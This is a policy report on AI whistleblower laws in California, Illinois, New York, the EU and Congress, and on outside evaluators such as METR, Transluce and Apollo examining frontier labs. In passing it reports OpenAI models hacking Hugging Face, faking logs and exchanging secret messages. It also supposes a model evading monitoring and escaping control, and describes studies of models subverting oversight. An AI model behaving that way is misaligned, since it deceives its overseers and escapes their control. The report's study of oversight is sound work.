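LawAI puts the maximum fine at $10,000 for each violation of SB 53's whistleblower rules, compared with $1 million for other violations of the law. A lawsuit by the employee could cost a company more. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the law provides neither compensatory nor punitive damages, and predicts long disputes over what employees can recover. LawAI, however, expects that they could recover damages, and SB 53 preserves the remedies available under other state laws.

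Protecting employees' shares is a particular problem. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. An employee may hold several years' salary in shares that they can sell only when the company allows it. SB 53 does not expressly prohibit companies from taking shares back. OpenAI threatened to do this in its exit agreements until it backed down in 2024.

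### How legislators narrowed the bill

Governor Newsom's expert advisers had recommended protecting contractors and other outsiders as well as employees. Early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, board members and corporate officers. Legislators removed these groups from the bill between September 2 and 5, 2025, according to the San Francisco Public Press, which reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Developers also use contractors for safety tests, so the change excluded some of the people most likely to discover what an unreleased model can do. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court to count them as an employee.

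Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He told the Public Press that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that the companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. The concern is real, since a disgruntled engineer could do great damage by revealing a training method. But SB 53 protects disclosures only to officials and certain colleagues, which already reduces the danger that secrets will reach a competitor.

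Senator Wiener called the law a bold new step because it protected people who reported unsafe practices that might be legal. The Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railroads had protected such people for years, including contractors. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy, who had supported an early draft, said a whistleblower would now need "a crystal ball" to predict how much damage a model would cause.

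SB 53 protects covered employees who warn about a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, provided it would be large enough and of a kind the law covers. The Public Press's comparison of whistleblower laws wrongly lists SB 53 as offering no protection before harm occurs. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, but legislators used that list to define which employees are covered, not what they can report.

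### Illinois, New York and Europe

Illinois's whistleblower rules, which take effect on January 1, 2027, extend California's protections to another state more than they improve on them. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for officers and directors. Covered employees may also use the state Attorney General's workplace hotline. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Illinois rules as stronger than California's because of the internal channel requirements, but California's SB 53 has all of these features, including a hotline.

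Illinois employees may get more help from the state's general Whistleblower Act. Since January 2025, it has protected those who report what they believe in good faith to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger does not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths.

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, yet AI workers there may be better protected than those in California. The Public Press reports that New York is relying on its general whistleblower law, which covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" whether or not anyone has broken a law. According to LawAI, this law also covers contractors, and the danger can be to a single person. But the law would do little for someone who works in San Francisco, where several leading AI companies have their main offices.

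The European Union adopted a general Whistleblower Directive in 2019, which each member state carries out through its own laws. Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the directive has covered reports of infringements of the Act since August 2, 2026. It protects employees, contractors, former staff, shareholders and job applicants. It also protects their relatives who might suffer retaliation at work, which LawAI considers relevant to the AI industry because spouses often both work in it.

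The directive protects employees only if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach of the rules. A "breach" can include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without clearly violating it. This could help an employee whose company was exploiting uncertainty about which models the AI Act covers. For example, lawyers disagree about whether a developer must notify the Commission of a powerful research model that it uses in Europe every day. If the developer never did so, an employee who reasonably thought it had to would have a good argument for protection.

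The AI Office opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. Gitau and colleagues call it the world's first whistleblowing channel specialized in AI. An American employee could use it but would have to rely on anonymity for protection, since European law would do little to stop an employer in California from firing them.

### The federal bill

Congress has considered a law that would go further. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, known as S.1792, is a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report any of these things:

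- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security weakness through which someone could steal AI technology that matches or exceeds the state of the art.

A reasonable belief would be enough for protection. The whistleblower could report to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the US Attorney General, any member of Congress, or a suitable person inside the company. If the company retaliated, the whistleblower would complain to the Department of Labor, and could usually sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A whistleblower who won would get the job back, double back pay and compensation. No employment contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration.

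The words "national security" are the most valuable part of the bill for a government trying to learn about a decisive capability. None of the three state AI laws protects a warning on that ground alone. However, the word "specific" is an important limit. Bullock and Arnold think the bill would probably not protect people who report highly speculative future harms.

The Senate committee responsible for health, education and labor has jurisdiction over S.1792, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed protections nearly identical to the bill's as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) considered this the proposal's best chance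 of a vote. They were still urging Congress to act in late August. If S.1792 does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

In July 2026, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports employees of AI companies, and a partner organization proposed amendments to the bill. Their main objection is to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". In the proposal, Gitau and colleagues argue that this wording would require a whistleblower to prove both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. The company could cite almost any response as evidence that it had acted appropriately. They want the bill to protect reports of the danger itself, as the law for federal employees has done for decades.

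They also want to cover people who test a company's models under a written agreement but work for someone else. Evaluators at an outside organization may see that a lab has misreported their results, but the bill might not protect them because the lab neither employs nor pays them.

Other amendments address the pressures on AI workers. The amended bill would explicitly count shares as part of back pay, and would treat it as retaliation if a company withdrew an employee's visa sponsorship because of their report. The Department of Labor could fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue, or roughly $680 million for Anthropic at its third-quarter revenue rate. Companies could no longer ask staff to sign agreements that seem to forbid reporting. The current bill makes such agreements unenforceable, but an employee who doesn't know this may still obey them. The group would also protect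 people who go public when the official channels have failed or a serious danger is imminent.

A rival proposal would still protect only employees who report illegal conduct. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would raise leading state laws against retaliation to a national standard. But the office's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes protection only for employees and contractors who report "a violation of federal AI law". A safety researcher who wanted to warn about a lawful danger would have less protection than under SB 53. The draft would also override for three years state laws aimed at AI model development, which might include parts of SB 53.

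In July, the two representatives and four colleagues introduced the part of the draft about frontier models as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). None of its nine sections is devoted to whistleblowers, and it does not include whistleblower protection among the subjects on which it would override state law. The bill might still help employees indirectly. It counts the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. If a developer illegally failed to report such an incident, its employees in California could report that violation under the state's general whistleblower law. LegiScan, a service that tracks legislation, listed the bill as pending in a House committee.

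### An engineer with a lawful secret

Suppose an engineer at a large developer in San Francisco sees that an unreleased model can now do most of the company's research. The company has broken no rule and had no accident. She believes the government should know, and considers writing to a federal agency. Her employer may or may not be able to legally fire her for this, depending on which law she relies on and, for two of the laws, on whether she worked in another state instead.

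| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Would it protect her report to a federal agency? |
|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | In force | No, because she doesn't think anyone has broken a law |
| SB 53 | In force | Only if she is a covered employee and reasonably believes there is a danger of catastrophe |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027 | Probably on much the same terms as SB 53, if she worked in Illinois |
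| General whistleblower laws of New York and Illinois | In force | Only if she worked there and believed the model posed a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 | No, because she is not reporting a breach of EU law to a European authority |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not passed as of late August | Possibly, if she could show a specific danger to national security |
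| Great American AI Act | Draft | No, because the company has not violated federal AI law |

Her best argument under SB 53 would be that a model doing so much research with so little human supervision might escape the company's control. She might well have reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe if she worked on safety and had seen the model evade monitoring, but probably not if she had seen only that it was very good at research. Her case would also be stronger if the company had said something misleading about the model's risks, since she could then report a violation.

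Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee could argue that her company's sudden lead in AI research threatened national security. The company might answer that it had responded appropriately by keeping the model secure, or that an American company's success was no danger to the United States. She would be safer reporting to a member of Congress than to an agency that studies AI but doesn't regulate it, since such an agency might not count as "regulatory".

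An employee might have an easier case if the model was badly guarded. The bill would protect her for reporting that thieves or a foreign government could steal state-of-the-art AI technology, without requiring her to prove any other danger. To explain why the weakness mattered, she would probably have to describe what the model could do.

Securities law might also help her if her employer's shares were publicly traded. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. If the company had falsely told investors that AI was barely speeding up its research, she could report this to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The agency has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012, according to Bullock and Arnold, so it has far more experience with such reports than any AI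 regulator. But securities law would not help her if the company had been honest with investors or had none.

Current whistleblower laws give an employee a reason to describe her company's model as more dangerous than she thinks it is. She may be protected if she works on safety and writes that the model might cause a catastrophe, but probably not if she writes only that her company is far ahead of everyone else and that the government should know.

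## What employees have revealed in practice

Employees of the leading AI companies have publicly criticized their employers many times since 2024, and some gave up a job or valuable shares to do so. They have exposed restrictive contracts and accused the companies of racing recklessly. But in the best-known cases, they did not publish test results or other measurements of an unreleased model. Employees may have given agencies such facts in confidence, so the public cases may not reflect everything officials have heard.

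### The OpenAI disputes of 2024

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or even admit that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all the shares they had already earned, which were probably worth millions of dollars.

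In a reply reproduced in the blog post *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he hadn't known about the provision but should have. Within about a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI promised former staff that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). So a disclosure to a journalist quickly changed the company's policy, but it was about contracts, and an official would have learned nothing from it about OpenAI's models.

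On June 4, thirteen current and former employees published an open letter, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues' *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six didn't give their names. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding benefits that staff have already earned;
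- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization;
- to let staff raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signers wrote that companies had "only weak obligations" to share what they knew with governments, and that nobody could rely on all of them to share it voluntarily. But they addressed the letter to the companies and revealed no particular capability. The Decoder noted at the time that OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline and had just formed a safety committee that included Altman. SB 53 has since met part of the second request, but meeting the fourth still depends on the companies.

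In July, whistleblowers filed a complaint about OpenAI with the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to The Washington Post, they alleged that the company's agreements required staff to seek permission before giving information to federal authorities and to give up the rewards the commission pays whistleblowers. This complaint went to a regulator, but it too was about contracts. Senator Chuck Grassley, who later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, raised the issue with OpenAI.

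That summer, Daniel Kokotajlo, a signer of the open letter who had left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that the company was "fairly close" to artificial general intelligence and not ready for it. An official could have treated this as an informed opinion, but it contained nothing specific to check.

### General warnings in 2026

More than 1,000 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on July 28. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need. This is more cautious than calling for a slowdown, which is how people often describe the statement. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

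According to the statement, the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research," a claim that matters a great deal to governments. The signers didn't say which company was closest, how close it was or what the evidence was. In a personal comment, Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities at Google, called the recent pace of progress "a shock". Officials outside the companies are unlikely to have kept up with progress that surprised someone whose job was to measure it.

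The statement was not really whistleblowing, since company leaders backed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta all signed, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. He also said he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. Agreement among fierce rivals makes the claim more credible, but they chose wording that revealed nothing about any one company.

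Jacob Coxon's resignation looked much more like a break with his employer. He had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, and announced on September 8 that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote in his post, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing toward "self-improving superintelligence". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) quotes his prediction that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and "revolutionize any field overnight".

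Coxon had unusually good access, because a pretraining researcher can know what the company expects from models it hasn't yet trained. This seems to be what frightened him. He told New York Magazine that he might be really scared of the models Anthropic was about to train, and that if those didn't scare him, the next generation certainly would. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, by the Chinese blogger 不懂经 (2026), summarizes the magazine's article, which is based on interviews with eight former employees of the leading labs.

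That is a warning about a particular company's next models from someone who worked on them, but it includes no forecast, score or date. Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, so he may have had no violation to report. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on the day he posted, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model on August 28 that was significantly more powerful than its best public one. That disclosure, made at the company's own press briefing about a mathematical result, is more specific about unreleased AI than anything in Coxon's post.

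Two of Coxon's colleagues supported him while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Officials couldn't get this kind of information about opinion inside the company from a system card. In the remarks Nolan quotes, neither man gave a measurement of what Anthropic's newest models could do.

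Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026), whose reporter complained that it left the public "unsure what to do next". The warnings also reached politicians. US lawmakers called for new rules (Reuters, *‘AI could kill all humans’*, 2026), and one House Democrat urged Congress to "act with urgency" (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). Julie Menin, the Speaker of the New York City Council, had urged AI whistleblowers to testify about a package of bills. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) listed Coxon as a witness for October 5.

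But Coxon was only partly responsible for the alarm. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #81* that the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown during the same days.

David Robinson quit OpenAI and criticized it in an essay for The Atlantic on October 3, but the reported passages are about how carefully the company works and reveal no capability that it had kept secret. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), so he presumably knew what the company had decided to leave out of them. In the essay, he argued that OpenAI looks for problems by trial and error, which guarantees periodic failures, and that these failures are growing "as systems get more capable." Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) adds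 that he pointed to the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed in July.

### Three firings at OpenAI

Employees who handle specific information take a greater risk. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. They denied any wrongdoing in an open letter a week later.

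Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, the evaluator the company had itself brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing materials. OpenAI replied that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. The company didn't give details, so outsiders can't judge who is right.

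The firings may discourage other staff from speaking, largely regardless of who is right. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the three researchers wrote that communications about their firing had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". A researcher who wasn't sure what the company allowed would have good reason to share less, even with an evaluator the company had invited. SB 53 wouldn't help much, since it doesn't protect reports to a private evaluator.

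By contrast, the cases of Hubinger and Marks, who worked for a different company, suggest that an employee can say AI might kill everyone and keep a senior job, at least at Anthropic. General warnings disclose no trade secrets, and chief executives now make them too. The facts that would help a government judge a company's lead are mostly confidential, so employees risk much more by revealing them.

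### When worried employees leave

Five days after Robinson's essay, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged researchers who prioritize safety to leave the frontier companies. He argued in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicted with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He disclosed no new facts about capability, and as an outsider he probably had few to disclose. But he conceded that staff who remain have "vastly more information and resources than the public".

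If many people took his advice, the companies would lose the employees most likely to warn a government. Those who remained would on average be less worried, or more willing to keep quiet. OpenAI has already lost a lot of senior safety staff. The Next Web counts three safety-related teams that the company disbanded between May 2024 and February 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists later exits, including those of OpenAI's heads of safety systems and ethics. A company that closed a safety team without reassigning its duties would also have fewer employees covered by SB 53's protections.

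However, leaving also makes people freer to talk, because they no longer have to worry about being fired. Six of the eight former employees who signed the right-to-warn letter gave their names, compared with one of the five current employees. Former employees may also be able to explain to officials what a company's published documents mean.

Former employees' knowledge goes out of date quickly, though. Someone who resigned from Anthropic in early September could describe the company's plans, but wouldn't have seen the later test results for Mythos 5.2. To learn of a decisive advance from a former employee, a government would need that person to leave and talk within weeks of seeing it.

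Some people who leave take jobs that give them a new view of the companies. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. He wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He also thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. He has presumably lost his daily access to Anthropic's models, but his experience could help METR ask better questions. Counting departures therefore overstates the loss to outside oversight.

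### Evidence from corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. In health care, where whistleblowers can often sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of cases, compared with 14% in other industries.

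Of the employees who exposed a fraud and whose names became public, 82% said that as a result they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

These figures cover only detected frauds. The same three economists later estimated, in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), that about a third of frauds come to light in normal times. If employees expose 17% of that third, they expose roughly 6% of all frauds. This estimate is rough because the two studies use different methods, but it suggests that insiders do not reliably reveal secrets.

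Employees might be even less likely to reveal a new capability than a fraud. Fraud is illegal and has victims, so an employee who discovers it usually knows that it is wrong and that an agency handles it. An engineer whose company has built a highly capable research system may just be proud of it. No agency pays rewards for reporting a lawful breakthrough, and the health care figures suggest rewards matter a lot.

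Companies can also limit who knows about a capability. If only 20 people had seen a model's test results, each would realize that managers could investigate all of them after a leak. But a small group may not be able to use a decisive capability for long without others noticing. If a model was doing most of a company's research, hundreds of engineers would probably be working with it every day. A secret hacking ability would be easier to confine to a few people, so I expect employees to be a better source on a large acceleration in research.

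Shares further complicate the comparison because news of a fraud usually lowers a company's share price, whereas news of a great technical lead might raise it, so a shareholder could gain from revealing the lead. The danger to an employee's wealth comes from what the government might do next. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026, export controls made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed what it could do. Employees who remember this know that a report about capability could reduce their company's sales.

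Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, although he still held shares in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Most of his former colleagues had more to lose by leaving. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which made his warning harder to dismiss as marketing.

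There is little good survey evidence on whether AI company staff know about their reporting channels or trust them. The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* can't substitute for a survey, because the signers were self-selected and nobody asked them about reporting. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI at 5%. That survey didn't cover whom the researchers would tell if they saw signs of such an outcome.

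## Outside auditors and evaluators who check what companies report

Outside evaluators can ask a company for measurements that its employees rarely reveal, and they have no job or shares there to lose if they publish something unwelcome. In autumn 2026, METR used Anthropic's internal records to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. No law required Anthropic to disclose this. But Anthropic had invited METR, and it decided how much of the evidence the public could read.

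A company can mislead itself as well as others. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. In a review published in May, METR (2026) wrote that the report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. OpenAI says one reason it invites outside assessors is that they protect a company against "self-confirmation".

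Outsiders can check a company in several ways, and a government would learn different things from each. In a compliance audit, auditors examine whether the company did what the law and its own framework require. In a capability evaluation, evaluators measure what one model can do. Embedded evaluators work inside the company with continuing access like an employee's, so they can also see how staff use unreleased models and how quickly new ones arrive.

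### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois is the only state that requires regular outside audits. According to Levi and colleagues, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Illinois act and assesses its internal compliance controls. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a law firm's summary, adds that auditors must have no financial conflicts and have demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety.

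The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send them to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Both law firms say the state receives the redacted report, so officials might learn no more from it than the public does. A company that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

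An auditor could confirm that a company had complied without revealing anything about its best model. The auditor might read the company's assessment of a powerful research model, check that staff completed it on time and put the promised safeguards in place, and then report substantial compliance without mentioning the model. Because the auditor has to explain only deviations, the report on a company with excellent records could be very short even if the company had a decisive capability.

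The ban on false statements is a partial exception. To check whether a company has misled people about catastrophic risk, an auditor would have to compare the company's public statements with its internal evidence. If the company had understated how well a model could hack, the auditor's explanation might reveal the model's real ability. But the ban might not cover a false statement about the pace of research.

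The audits will also be slow. If an auditor examined all of 2028 and reported the following spring, the state might not learn about a January 2028 violation for more than a year.

### Testing a model before its release

Capability evaluations are more directly useful to a government that wants to know how strong a model is. Some AI companies let outside organizations test a model shortly before release. METR published summaries of such evaluations for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026, and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22.

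Thirteen days after METR published the first of these summaries, OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased prototype, began hacking Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it tests models for deceptive behavior and now works as an embedded evaluator, but its main reasons are sound. Some of the worst losses of control may happen while a model is still inside the company. Much of the danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which can't be measured by testing the model alone.

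The same limits apply to a government trying to detect a decisive lead. Outsiders who test a company's next product can show how good that product is shortly before customers find out for themselves, but not whether the company already has something much better, or how long it took to build.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR answered some of these questions with a longer study. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

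For this assessment, METR's staff relied on records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, highlights an especially useful fact that METR received, the date when each model became available to most employees. These dates let METR place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as its products.

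Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and results that someone can grade. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

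The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumptions about task difficulty, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

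Brinsa notes that the newest unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a one-time jump. An outsider with only the public models would have had weaker evidence for this. But a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

METR then asked what had caused the acceleration, and was confident that it was not faster growth in training compute. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher said that some experiments had once not been worth a day or two of programming, but that AI now let staff test far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

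In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR considered this very loose evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, a researcher who prepares an experiment 12 times faster may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to prevent further acceleration over the next year. A government worried about a company's growing lead would want to know this and could not have learned it from testing a single model.

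### What the public could not see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

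These rights helped readers judge how complete the report was, but METR said readers still had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". An official could not tell from the public benchmark analysis alone whether Anthropic's progress had barely accelerated or nearly tripled in speed. METR had other evidence for its estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but much of that evidence was hidden.

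Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster. That is a stronger reason to withhold the details from rivals than from a government agency that can protect secrets. Giving officials a confidential version could address much of the concern.

METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version of it. The public report described AI as significantly speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version, which Brinsa quotes, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup factor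 of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But they thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, 113 days after the date of the assessment and five days before Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

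A compliance auditor might well have accepted Anthropic's public statement, because 1.97 is less than 2. METR noticed the problem because it was asking how fast research was moving and had read the private report.

### The limits OpenAI set

OpenAI gave outsiders a narrower view of the Hugging Face attack. It let METR and Redwood Research examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, Mission Local reports, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed them.

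They still found the faked logs and secret messages that make the models' behavior look deceptive. But they could not determine what OpenAI had known and when. That may matter to a government as much as what the models did, because the answer would help show whether the company would have raised the alarm on its own.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators broader access on September 12. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that Altman was matching Anthropic's pledge to give such evaluators the same level of access as employees. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with outside auditors or evaluators.

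Anthropic announced its arrangement on October 15, when most of METR's 11-week study was already over. Six METR employees would get company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR would publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic could require it to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

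A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail:

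- Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks of access from early December to a handful of models, including at least one that is used only inside the company.
- They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected internal tests and many records of earlier training and evaluation runs.
- They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce may publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed.
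- OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce or its staff.
- OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models.

The last restriction matters most for a government trying to learn of a secret lead. Transluce might find something remarkable about an internal model and be unable to publish it. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the published terms don't mention sending them to any government. Transluce and OpenAI plan to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027.

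Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the company's control over them or their successors. The team will follow models through training, testing and internal use, and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Like Transluce, however, it is studying how models behave, not how quickly they are improving. Evaluators could work inside a company for months on such a project without measuring how far ahead the company is.

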